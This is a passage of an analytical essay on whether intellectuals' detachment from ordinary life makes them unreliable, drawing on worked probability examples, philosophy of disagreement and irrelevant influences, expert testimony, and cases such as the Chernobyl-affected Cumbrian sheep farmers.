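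Some accusations of corruption leave more room for the accused to be right. In an example from *Science-related populism* (Mede and Schäfer, 2020), Mexico's president Andrés Manuel López Obrador complained that "mafia" scientists wasted public money on travel to conferences. A scientist could do this and still publish only true results. The paper also describes a study of two right-wing Finnish websites whose writers and readers mostly accepted scientific method but thought that a corrupt research community misapplied it to immigration. They believed the professors were wrong about immigration, but they would have to change their minds if research they considered honest reached the professors' conclusions.

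People who accept a mild version of the charge against intellectuals often reject the harsher ones. Mede and colleagues count someone as a populist about science only if the person believes that ordinary people are virtuous, that academics are not, that the people should have a say over research, and that the people should determine what counts as true. Only a minority of the 1,050 Swiss the researchers interviewed in 2019 held all four beliefs. Refuting the charge that intellectuals are corrupt therefore does not answer most of their critics.

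### How often the public is right against the intellectuals

An invented example shows how often intellectuals could be right on specific issues even if the unreliability claim is true. Suppose that most intellectuals give the right answer to 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, and most of the public give the right answer to 60. Suppose also that a mistake by one group on a question makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely.

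Of the 80 questions the intellectuals get right, the public then gets 60 percent, or 48, right and 32 wrong. Of the 20 questions the intellectuals get wrong, the public gets 12 right and 8 wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two groups disagree when exactly one of them is right, so these two disagree on 32 + 12 = 44 questions. The intellectuals are right on 32 of these, or about 73 percent.

When the two groups disagree, the chance that the intellectuals are right drops from 80 to 73 percent, and when they agree it rises to 48 out of 56, or about 86 percent. For a citizen choosing between the two on a disputed issue, 73 percent is the relevant figure. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006), a paper on how to respond when someone else reaches a different conclusion, also defines an equal by the chance of being wrong given a disagreement. Your friend is your equal on a question if you think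 that the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it.

The example also shows that populists cannot consistently say that the public is usually right when it disagrees with intellectuals unless they also say that the public is right more often on the whole set of questions. When the two groups agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right or wrong together, so these questions add equally to both scores. The intellectuals' lead of 20 questions therefore comes entirely from the questions on which the groups disagree, where intellectuals are right on 32 and the public on 12. In the same way, if intellectuals are right more often than the public on any set of yes-or-no questions, they must be right on most of the questions in that set on which the two disagree.

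This result doesn't depend on the independence assumption, but the figures of 44, 73 percent and 12 do. The table keeps the scores at 80 and 60 and varies only how many mistakes the two groups share.

| Questions both groups get wrong | Questions on which they disagree | Intellectuals right | Public right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 (67%) | 20 |
| 8 (independent errors) | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 |
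| 15 | 30 | 25 (83%) | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 0 |

The more mistakes the groups share, the less often the public can correct the intellectuals. In the last row, the public makes every mistake the intellectuals make and 20 more of its own. It gets 60 questions right, but never one that the intellectuals get wrong.

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. According to *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a psychology paper, people's judgments rarely are, because people watch the same news, visit the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. Some questions are also hard for everyone, so even people who have never met make the same mistakes. Both points suggest that the public is right and the intellectuals wrong on fewer than 12 questions in 100. But if intellectuals are detached, living in different places, reading different things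 and knowing different people, they should share fewer mistakes with the public than a group living among it would, which moves the example in the other direction, towards the top row.

But even in the top row, the public can't be right against the intellectuals more than 20 times, because the intellectuals make only 20 mistakes. The populist claim that intellectuals live in a separate world is a reason to think the public catches more of those mistakes, but populists need a different argument to show that there are many to catch.

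A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. Elga points out that one may regard the same adviser as an equal in arithmetic but as less than an equal on euthanasia. Suppose intellectuals are right on 90 percent of 150 technical questions and on half of 50 questions about ordinary work and family life, for an overall score of 80 percent. Suppose also that the public is right on 60 percent of each kind and that the two groups' errors are independent. The groups then disagree on 63 technical questions, of which intellectuals are right on 54, and on 25 questions about work and family, of which the public is right on 15.

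These figures are invented, but they describe roughly the world Lind has in mind when he exempts the hard sciences. In such a world, someone could cite the intellectuals' excellent overall score and still give bad advice about whom to believe on low-wage work. The score also depends on which questions are counted. If, as the philosopher Joseph Heath argues, populists choose the issues on which ordinary people and experts disagree most, campaign issues are not a fair sample of the questions on which intellectuals have opinions.

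### Whether the consistency is trivial

A critic of intellectuals could accept all this and find it beside the point. When people call professors out of touch, they mean that one shouldn't rely on what professors say, not that living in an expensive city makes a person's beliefs false. Pointing out that the professors might be right doesn't answer that criticism.

Much of this is fair. It is easy to show that the two claims are consistent, and Lind relies on this himself when he says in The Smart Set that populists were often wrong about the issues and right about intellectuals. But the point is still worth making against some people. Trump's op-ed and Orbán's example of the fallen tree both imply that intellectuals are wrong whenever they contradict the public. Defenders of experts make the opposite mistake if they treat experts' successes as proof that experts understand ordinary people.

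The critic's claim that intellectuals are unreliable also allows them to be right on many specific issues. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, intellectuals get only 50 right and the public gets 60, with independent errors. On average, they would disagree on 50 questions, and the intellectuals would be right on 20 of those. A citizen who knew nothing else about a disputed issue should therefore side with the public, but intellectuals would be right far too often to dismiss a view because they hold it.

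The critic also has to say what intellectuals are less reliable than. Lind's essay suggests that they are less reliable than they would be if they knew more about how other people live, since he wants to send them to work in a warehouse. If detachment had lowered their score from 90 to 80 and the public scored 60, Lind would be right, but the public would still do well to listen to them. A critic who wants people to trust common sense instead has to show that detachment, or something else, has made intellectuals less reliable than the public.

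Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, makes this bolder comparison. In Reason (2016), he says that fewer than 40 percent of psychology papers replicate (give the same result when other researchers repeat the study) and that microeconomic papers are wrong 40 percent of the time. He concludes that people are entitled to listen to their grandmothers, who he says have a better track record than policymakers. But he gives no figure for the grandmothers' track record. If microeconomic papers are wrong 40 percent of the time, they are as accurate as the public in the invented example, and would be right in half of their disagreements with it.

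In an essay on nationalism, Orwell (1945) did compare the two groups, and thought the English intelligentsia had been more wrong than the common people about the course of the Second World War. By his account, the average left-wing intellectual had believed that Britain had lost the war in 1940, that the Germans were bound to overrun Egypt in 1942, and that Allied bombing was making no impression on Germany. Orwell was judging from memory and gave no matching list of what the common people had believed. He explained the errors by partisan loyalty. These intellectuals hated the British ruling class, he wrote, and so couldn't admit that its plans might work. Their loyalties set them apart from most of their compatriots, so the case fits the unreliability claim if detachment includes having unusual values. But it doesn't support the idea that they went wrong because they didn't know how ordinary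 people lived.

Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn which horse won. One of them can't conclude that she is the better judge by going through the races on which they disagreed and assuming that she was probably right each time. Unless she already had reason to think herself better, their disagreements aren't evidence of who made more mistakes. The same applies to a professor who takes the public's rejection of free trade as evidence of its ignorance, and to Trump when he asks why voters should trust people who "have made every wrong decision." Both assume their own views are right when they judge the other side's reliability. To find out which group is more reliable on tariffs, someone would have to compare what both predicted with what later happened to prices and jobs.

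## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Critics of intellectuals rarely have a count of right and wrong answers to show how reliable intellectuals are. More often they explain why intellectuals hold some view and treat the explanation as a reason to distrust it. If p stands for the view in question, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intellectuals believe p because of their social position.
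2. Their social position has no bearing on whether p is true.
3. So their belief in p deserves less trust.

Lind argues this way when he says that intellectuals usually prescribe "More education!" for inequality because they did well at school themselves. In The Smart Set he calls it "natural, but still stupid and lazy" for them to conclude that everyone should go to college.

The explanation may be correct, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. Lind's next point does. He says that most jobs in advanced economies require no higher education beyond a little vocational training, and that janitors will vastly outnumber professors for the foreseeable future. If janitors earn too little, he thinks it makes more sense to organise unions, raise the minimum wage or restrict low-wage immigration than to help janitors get degrees. This objection would be just as strong if every advocate of college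 had hated school. But if most new jobs did require a degree, Lind would have only his explanation about professors' careers, and the professors might be right.

The point about jobs also has a possible answer. If some janitors trained as nurses, employers would have fewer janitors to choose from and might have to pay the rest more. How much more depends on how many people left cleaning work and how employers responded. Economists can study both without knowing how well the people debating the issue did at school.

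### Whether social position causes the belief

Lind infers the cause of intellectuals' beliefs from the match between what they recommend and how they have lived, but that match could arise in other ways. A teenager who already thinks that school is the way to a good life is more likely to become a professor, so the belief may have led to the career. Professors may also recommend college because they have read that graduates earn more.

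Lind has spent most of his life in one of the occupations he criticises and still prefers unions to degrees, so social position doesn't settle everyone's opinions. But his argument only requires that more intellectuals favour college than would do so if they had seen the same evidence but lived like other people. Nobody can observe that directly, but a survey could compare professors who found school easy with professors who failed exams or dropped out for a few years. If both groups recommended college equally often, that would count against Lind's explanation.

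### Causes that are also reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it. A man who expects rain on Tuesday because his horoscope predicted it may still be right. But some explanations of why a person holds a belief do bear on whether it is true, and the word "because" can introduce either kind.

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a labour economist's job may lead her to believe that a tariff eliminated jobs, because it gives her access to employment records. Her social position then influences her belief through evidence, so pointing to that position is no criticism of the belief.

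Whether an intellectual's social position bears on the truth of a belief has to be checked for each belief. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that influenced someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. In her example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it bears directly on someone else's belief about where she was born.

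Lind's complaint about education is partly an objection to where intellectuals' beliefs come from and partly a better objection, to their reasoning. He says that intellectuals generalise from "their own highly atypical life experiences." A professor's success at school is some evidence about what schooling does for people, but it is a sample of one, taken from the people whom school suited best. This criticism would be a good one whatever the professor's social position, but it applies only to professors who rely on their own lives. If they rely on studies of thousands of graduates, a critic has to find the fault in the studies.

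Lind treats cosmopolitanism, which he calls an occupational deformation, similarly. He believes scholarship should have no borders, and he finds phrases such as "Aryan science" and "bourgeois scholarship" chilling, but he thinks professors mistakenly turn a good rule for scholarship into a political ideal. Working in three countries may give a professor some evidence that foreigners deserve the same respect as compatriots, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a welfare state can survive free immigration, which is the issue on which Lind attacks cosmopolitanism.

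### Why the origin of a belief can still matter

If someone's position influenced a belief but has no bearing on its truth, learning this may give us less reason to hold the belief. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, meaning that it weakens the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false.

Goldman gives an example without using the term. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. If he said the last car was a red Ford, you no longer have any reason to think so, though you haven't learned that he was wrong. Populists who argue from detachment are saying, in effect, that intellectuals can't see the ordinary life they talk about.

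The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem about his own beliefs. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture whose text is in the Gifford Archives, he compares his strongly political upbringing to a religious one, because both instil intense belief in things that most other people think false. Vavova recounts another of his examples. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both had heard the same arguments. (The distinction is between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried," and sentences that are true because of how the world is.) Cohen concluded that "in some sense of 'because', and in some sense of 'Oxford'" he believed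 in the distinction because he went to Oxford. He found this disturbing, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Some philosophers think Cohen's worry is unfounded. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply named after Cohen's lecture, Boot argues that the case against beliefs we owe to our upbringing confuses the cause of a belief with a reason for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good evidence for a belief could regard it as luck that his upbringing led him to it.

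Vavova answers Dworkin with the example of a person who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine, but she would be foolish to stay confident and assume she was lucky enough to be given a true belief. Vavova also imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You find the evidence that they do overwhelming, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you to say that they hid cues in the video for half the participants to push them towards one reading of the data, and that everyone who received the cues came to the intended conclusion. They won't tell you which half you were in.

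You can't reasonably argue that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the lucky half, because that argument assumes the belief in question is true. The experimenters could in theory have seen hidden cues too, but nothing suggests they did, whereas you know there is a one-in-two chance that you did. Vavova thinks this difference between a mere possibility of error and evidence of error explains why some influences should worry us and others shouldn't.

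She turns this into the principle that you should revise your confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it, meaning a reason that doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She rejects the more demanding principle that you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, and nobody can independently prove that all their faculties work, so that principle would leave us with almost no beliefs.

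Cohen's case is harder than the pet experiment because neither university had hidden any cues in its lectures. Vavova still thinks he should have been less confident, if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. He had picked Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts, and he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well. If two equally good universities reliably produce opposite opinions from the same arguments, something other than the arguments is affecting people, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was affecting only Harvard. He would have had one if, for example, he had known that students tended to copy Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction because he was so charismatic, and that Oxford's philosophers were dull.

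According to Vavova, White argues that learning the origin of a belief troubles us only because it reminds us that intelligent people disagree. She replies that evidence of influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. Their dispute makes little difference to the populist charge when people already disagree about the issue. It would matter more for questions on which the public has adopted the intellectuals' view and no one is left to object.

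### What a professor should conclude

An intellectual who learns that her opinion is common in her circle but rare outside it may or may not be in Cohen's position. Suppose labour economists and trade union researchers have read the same studies with equal care, but most of the economists recommend college and most of the union researchers recommend a higher minimum wage. A member of either group who has no reason to think her own group better placed to judge should lose some confidence.

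Her position is different when she disagrees with citizens who haven't read the studies, because she could explain the disagreement by her better evidence without assuming that she is right about college. A critic could still say that the researchers had lives like hers, which raises the separate problem of many experts sharing one bias. But the critic would need some evidence that the shared background affected the results.

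If reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as some philosophers believe, a professor might also say that her opinion is one of several acceptable ones. This reply may suit the law professors' cosmopolitanism, which is partly a view about what matters, better than a claim about wages. Vavova points out that the reply doesn't remove the worry entirely, because a person can be swayed into breaking her own standards. A professor does this if she demands that other people's policies pay for themselves but never asks how a borderless world would pay for pensions.

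There may also be a middle ground between ignoring an influence and giving up the belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases," in which learning about an irrelevant factor causes worry but doesn't justify dropping the belief. Yarandi argues that the person then has a practical reason to do something about the worry. Looking at the evidence again would be an obvious choice. Lind's proposal that intellectuals spend time in a warehouse makes most sense as this kind of response, since he doesn't suggest that they change their minds before they go.

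### Ordinary beliefs have causes too

The same argument applies to everyone else. A steelworker may favour a tariff because his job depends on it, and a retired farmer may distrust cities because everyone he grew up with did. If a belief deserves less trust whenever its holder's social position helped cause it, then most beliefs deserve less trust, including the populist's belief that intellectuals are out of touch.

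Hazlett gives examples of voters on both the right and the left who take their views from politicians, in response to populists who say that ordinary people think for themselves. In January 2019 Donald Trump said that 20,000 migrant children had been brought into the country illegally in the previous month, but FactCheck.org found no evidence for this in the available statistics. CNN reported that Bernie Sanders had repeated the same false claim about health spending for ten years. Their supporters often received such claims through social media posts and advertising. Hazlett also notes that some people treat an opinion leader's lack of credentials as a kind of credential, because they think it proves that he doesn't belong to the corrupt elite. This influence also has no bearing on the truth, since a person can lack credentials and be wrong.

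The comparison also limits what defenders of experts can claim. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to largely the same cognitive biases as novices, and concludes that freedom from bias can't be the reason to prefer an expert's judgment. Even if he is right, experts who are as prone as novices to see what they expect may still know more, for example because they have read the accident reports.

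The symmetry objection, that the public's beliefs have social causes too, works well against anyone who trusts the public more than intellectuals *because* intellectuals' beliefs have social causes. It works less well against two other positions. A populist might say that ordinary people's circumstances give them relevant knowledge that intellectuals lack, as a nurse's job does on the question of whether a hospital has enough staff. Someone else might distrust intellectuals without trusting the public any more than them, because intellectuals are the ones asking others to take their word for things. Showing that the public is also biased doesn't give that person a reason to believe intellectuals.

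### How much an expert's word is worth

We can use probability theory to work out when detachment reduces the value of an expert's word, and by how much. Suppose a citizen can't judge whether p is true and thinks it as likely as not. She consults an expert who asserts p 90 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. In 200 such cases, p would be true in 100 and false in 100. The expert would assert p in 90 of the true cases and 20 of the false ones, so 90 of the 110 assertions would be correct. When the citizen hears the expert assert p, she should therefore raise its probability from 50 percent to 90/110, or about 82 percent.

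Suppose that detachment makes the expert more likely to assert p when it is false, so that she does so in 50 percent of those cases. She would then make 140 assertions, 90 of them still correct, and the probability of p after hearing her would be 64 percent. If she asserted p in 90 percent of the false cases as well, her assertion would be no better evidence than the reading of White's broken thermometer, and the citizen should stay at 50 percent.

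A citizen multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of the two rates, a ratio Goldman also uses in his analysis of expert agreement. The table shows the result for someone who starts undecided and for someone who starts out giving p only a 20 percent chance of being true, as many people do when an expert contradicts common sense.

| Expert asserts p when it is false | Ratio | Probability of p, starting at 50% | Probability of p, starting at 20% |
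|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 50% | 20% |

If an expert would assert p whether or not it is true, the assertion gives citizens no reason to believe p is false. It would count against p only if the expert were more likely to assert p when it is false than when it is true. People who treat an intellectual's endorsement as a mark against an idea are making this stronger assumption, which a bias towards p doesn't justify.

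A bias can also make an expert more informative when she goes against it. Suppose professors are so fond of schooling that they recommend it in 98 percent of the cases where it would help and 70 percent of the cases where it wouldn't. If a citizen starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that schooling would help, a professor's recommendation raises that only to 58 percent. But if the professor declines to recommend it, which happens in 2 percent of the cases where it would help and 30 percent of the cases where it wouldn't, the probability falls to about 6 percent. It would fall only to 11 percent if the unbiased expert at the start of the example declined, since she does so in 10 percent and 80 percent of those cases.

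All these rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. Knowing that an economist grew up rich doesn't tell us how often she endorses false claims about wages. Goldman cites a 1999 study that illustrates the kind of evidence we would want. It compared published reports on new cancer drugs by who funded the research, and found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Even this gap doesn't prove bias by itself, since companies might have sponsored research mainly on their most promising drugs. Money is also a different influence from detachment. Lind offers no comparable evidence, such as a count of how often scholars from sheltered and less sheltered backgrounds reached different conclusions from the same data.

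### When the reader can check the argument

The calculation applies to a citizen who has only the expert's word. If she can follow and check the expert's argument, the expert's background matters much less. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives the example of a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If a listener has only their word, she should trust the geologist far more. But if both present full and equally good technical cases, and the listener understands them and finds that the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

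When a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts come to believe it because they have seen that evidence. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists, but someone who has already examined the evidence doesn't need that sign.

Yudkowsky compares this to a sidewalk that a sprinkler makes slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery for 90 percent of the time that it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9 percent. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The night affected the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. For a claim and an expert who believes it, the corresponding formula is:

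P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Likewise, detachment can affect which conclusions an intellectual accepts, but it can't make a given argument better or worse. If a reader has worked through the case for free college and thinks it is 70 percent likely to be right, learning that the writer went to Yale gives them no reason to change that estimate. Readers can also check Lind's point about janitors by looking up how many jobs require a degree, whether or not Lind knows any janitors.

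Few readers get this far in practice, and Yudkowsky acknowledges some of the obstacles. The listener has to understand the argument, or it is only impressive noise. Judging a single step may take an intuition that the expert spent thirty years acquiring. Good experts are also more likely to know of evidence against the claim, so a reader who has checked the whole argument may still not know what the writer left out.

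A writer's detachment can matter even to a careful reader, because it can lead the writer to leave out a relevant fact. Every figure in a proposal for free evening classes could be correct, yet its author might never have thought about who looks after a night cleaner's children. A reader who knows that the author has never worked nights has a hint about where to look for a missing fact. Once she has looked, the author's biography again adds very little, whether or not she found a problem.

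### When the reader has to choose between experts

Most people can't check most arguments on most subjects. Goldman asks what they can do when two apparent experts disagree. He suggests five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, how many other experts agree with each, and what other experts think of their competence. A hospital cleaner could try all five if she heard an economist recommend free college and a union researcher recommend a higher minimum wage.

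She may not be able to assess their arguments directly, because many of their claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But she can watch how they respond to each other. If the researcher answers each of the economist's points, and the economist never answers the researcher's question about who will clean the hospitals, Goldman would count this as some evidence that the researcher knows more. He warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

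Counting the experts on each side is of limited help. Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on the opinions of their leaders. An extra expert adds weight only if he would have been at least somewhat likely to notice a mistake in the others' view. Asking other experts about the two rivals' competence, or looking at their degrees, has a related weakness. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered the field's methods and know what the field regards as its basic facts. The cleaner can use a doctorate to tell an economist from an impostor, but not to discover a bias that the examiners share with the candidate.

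Detachment fits best under interests and biases. If the cleaner had excellent evidence that one of the two was biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman would say she was justified in trusting the other. But she has grounds to suspect both, since the economist works for a university and the researcher for a union. Goldman thinks a bias across a whole discipline is more serious than one person's financial interest, because it is harder for an outsider to see. He mentions feminist philosophers who argue that a field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect relevant evidence or to appreciate its importance. Populists could say the same about class, given how few professors came from the poorest homes, but they would still have to identify evidence that the field missed.

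Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, even though novices might seem unable to judge them. He points out that a statement only specialists can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check at another. Only specialists can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether they were right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that other people lack. Novices can test a mechanic in the same way, by seeing whether the air conditioner works after the repair.

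Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. The cleaner's problem is worse, because nobody can switch free college on and off to see what happens to wages. If her pay goes up five years after the government introduces free college, the economist will say the policy caused the increase, and the researcher will point out that the minimum wage rose in the same period.

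## When everyday experience helps and when it misleads

The hospital cleaner can't tell which expert is right about wages, but she knows things that neither expert does. She knows how long a ward takes to clean when two people are off sick, and whether her colleagues would turn up to evening classes after a shift. Social scientists call this local knowledge, which people gain by living or working in particular places, jobs and circumstances. Being out of touch harms an expert's judgment most on questions that need this kind of evidence. On many other questions, people learn very little from everyday experience, and on a few they learn something false.

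### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 article against central economic planning. He complained that people had come to treat scientific knowledge as the only kind. He argued that almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else in knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place." His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo vessels that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows about short-lived opportunities.

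Hayek thought planners could not simply collect this local knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A ministry might know that a tenth of the cargo space leaving a port last year was empty. To fill the space on a particular ship, someone has to know that it sails on Thursday with room for forty crates. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make such decisions.

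Hayek allowed that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and he pointed out that local people need information from elsewhere. In a market, prices provide some of it. If a tin mine closes abroad, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it. A manufacturer can therefore run his workshop better than any ministry could without knowing why tin has become expensive. Hayek's argument does not imply that the public understands tariffs or immigration better than economists, because a national policy affects thousands of places and no one has firsthand experience of them all.

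### The sheep farmers and the scientists

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and in early May heavy rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. British officials first said there was nothing to worry about. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last about three weeks. In July it extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions were not lifted until 2012. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and described the episode in several papers, including *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* in 1996.

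Scientists based the three-week forecast on what they knew about clay soils. Clay binds caesium so tightly that plants can't take it up, so the scientists expected new grass to grow clean once the sheep had eaten the contaminated grass, and the lambs to excrete the caesium already in their bodies. But the Cumbrian fells, the open hills where the sheep graze, have acid, peaty soils in which the caesium stayed mobile. The grass roots took it up, and the sheep went on eating it.

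The farmers didn't know the chemistry of caesium either, but they knew how hill farming worked, and several of the officials' suggestions showed that the officials did not. Officials suggested keeping the lambs longer on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers had little of it and needed it for winter feed. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, but one farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it. Scientists tested bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on plots of hillside and fencing sheep in on the plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition if fenced in. By Wynne's account, the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment for much the reason the farmers had given.

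The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby nuclear complex at Sellafield, where officials had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the caesium had a Chernobyl "fingerprint." Fallout contains two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other, so their ratio indicates the fallout's age. The scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right, but they could not prove it, because caesium has no smell or taste and only the scientists could measure it.

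Detachment from farming explains some of these errors better than others. Anyone who had spent a year with a Cumbrian flock would have known about the straw and the fences. But a chemist with no experience of farming could have avoided the mistaken forecast by testing some peat.

In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the farmers were experts without certificates rather than laypeople, since they had spent their lives learning about sheep and fells. A London bus driver would have been as ignorant of hill farming as the scientists were, and a national poll on the bentonite experiment would have been useless. So the case supports asking people with relevant experience, who are often a tiny minority, but it gives little support to the idea that the public in general knows better than experts.

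### "Not ours"

At a panel in Newcastle before the Brexit referendum, the political scientist Anand Menon told the audience that most economists expected leaving the European Union to reduce Britain's GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. A woman shouted back, "That's your bloody GDP. Not ours."

She could have a point even if the economists were right. Suppose 20 people in the capital earn 100 each and 80 people elsewhere earn 50 each, for a total of 6,000. The economy then grows by 5 percent, or 300, and all of the increase goes to the capital, where everyone now earns 115. The growth figure is correct, and average income has risen from 60 to 63, but four in five citizens earn the same as before.

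Something like this happened in Britain. A week after the referendum, Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, gave a speech called *Whose Recovery?* in which he said, citing official statistics, that only London and the South East had returned to their output per head before the 2008 financial crisis. The heckler could not have worked out regional output from her own experience, but she could tell from it that the national figure was worth breaking down by region.

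Her remark is a weaker answer to the forecast itself. The economists predicted a fall in GDP, and people who gained nothing from growth can still lose in a decline. If the invented economy shrank by 300, the loss might fall on a factory outside the capital or on the taxes that pay for everyone's hospitals. Her remark was a good reply to anyone who inferred from GDP alone that she would be worse off. But to show that she would not be, she needed to know who would bear the loss, and people can't learn that from growing up in the north-east.

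Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found a similar mismatch between the question experts answer correctly and the question people have in mind. Their 2013 paper, *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared how a panel of leading American economists and a sample of the public responded to statements on economic policy. The shares agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the difference was largest where the economists agreed most with one another. For example, more than nine in ten economists but fewer than a quarter of the public agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules such as fuel economy standards for cars. Telling people what the economists thought did little to change their answers.

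Sapienza and Zingales suggest that the disagreement isn't simply due to public ignorance, because economists answer such questions literally and accept the assumptions built into them, while other people do not. In textbook models, a carbon tax is cheap partly because the government can return the revenue or use it to cut other taxes. A voter who expects the government to waste the money may be judging the tax she thinks she would get. The economists could be right about the tax in the model while the voter is right about the tax in her country, but whether she is right depends on whether the government would in fact waste the money.

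### Standpoint theory

Hayek's shipper learns about ships. Standpoint theory makes a more ambitious claim, that people low in a social hierarchy can come to understand the hierarchy itself better than those above them. The idea goes back to Marxist writing about workers, and feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, developed it in the 1980s. In the version that the philosopher Alison Wylie defends, it has three parts:

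1. People's social position shapes and limits what they are likely to know.
2. On some questions, especially about how power works, people in subordinate positions can have an advantage over people in dominant ones.
3. Nobody has this advantage automatically. A standpoint is an achievement, which people reach by thinking critically about their position and how it came about, usually together with others.

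A housekeeper who lives in her employer's home has to learn his habits, moods and expectations to keep her job, while he can get by without knowing anything about her life. She therefore has information that he lacks. But if he never pays her for late evenings, she may simply conclude that he is mean. She might begin to see unpaid overtime as a pattern only after comparing notes with other housekeepers and asking why none of them has a written contract. According to the theory, that insight depends on the comparing and asking as well as on the job.

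The third part distinguishes standpoint theory from populism. Populists who trust common sense credit people with insight for being ordinary, while a standpoint theorist can say that most housekeepers have not yet achieved a standpoint. The third part also matters for intellectuals, because Harding thought researchers could learn to start their questions from the lives of people unlike themselves.

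The main objection, which the philosopher Helen Longino pressed, is circularity. If we use the housekeepers' own standards to decide that their view is better than the employers', we assume what we set out to prove. If we have an independent way to tell which view is accurate, that method, and not anyone's standpoint, seems to justify the conclusion. Many housekeepers are also immigrants, and some are men, so it is unclear whose position within the group counts as privileged.

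The objection is serious for the view that a whole group sees society more accurately, but less so for the narrower claim that certain people are more likely to notice certain things. Timesheets and bank records could show whether employers pay for late evenings. An employer could check them as well as a housekeeper could, but he would have had no reason to look.

### Which questions researchers ask

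People who notice different things may also choose to study different things. Abramitzky and colleagues found that a father's occupation predicts which discipline a professor enters. They infer that fathers' occupations also affect the direction of research, since what a society learns depends partly on who enters which field.

Research can lean in this way even when every study is correct. Suppose a country's economists publish 100 correct studies of low pay, 95 on the benefits of education and 5 on unpredictable working hours. A minister who reads them all will know a lot about education and very little about how it affects a parent to learn on Sunday which days she will work that week. The minister may reasonably conclude that education is the best-supported remedy for low pay, when it is only the most studied one.

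Detachment might therefore affect which questions intellectuals study more than how they answer them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Abramitzky and colleagues show that family background is linked to discipline, but not that scholars from poorer homes would have studied working hours.

### Intuition and analysis

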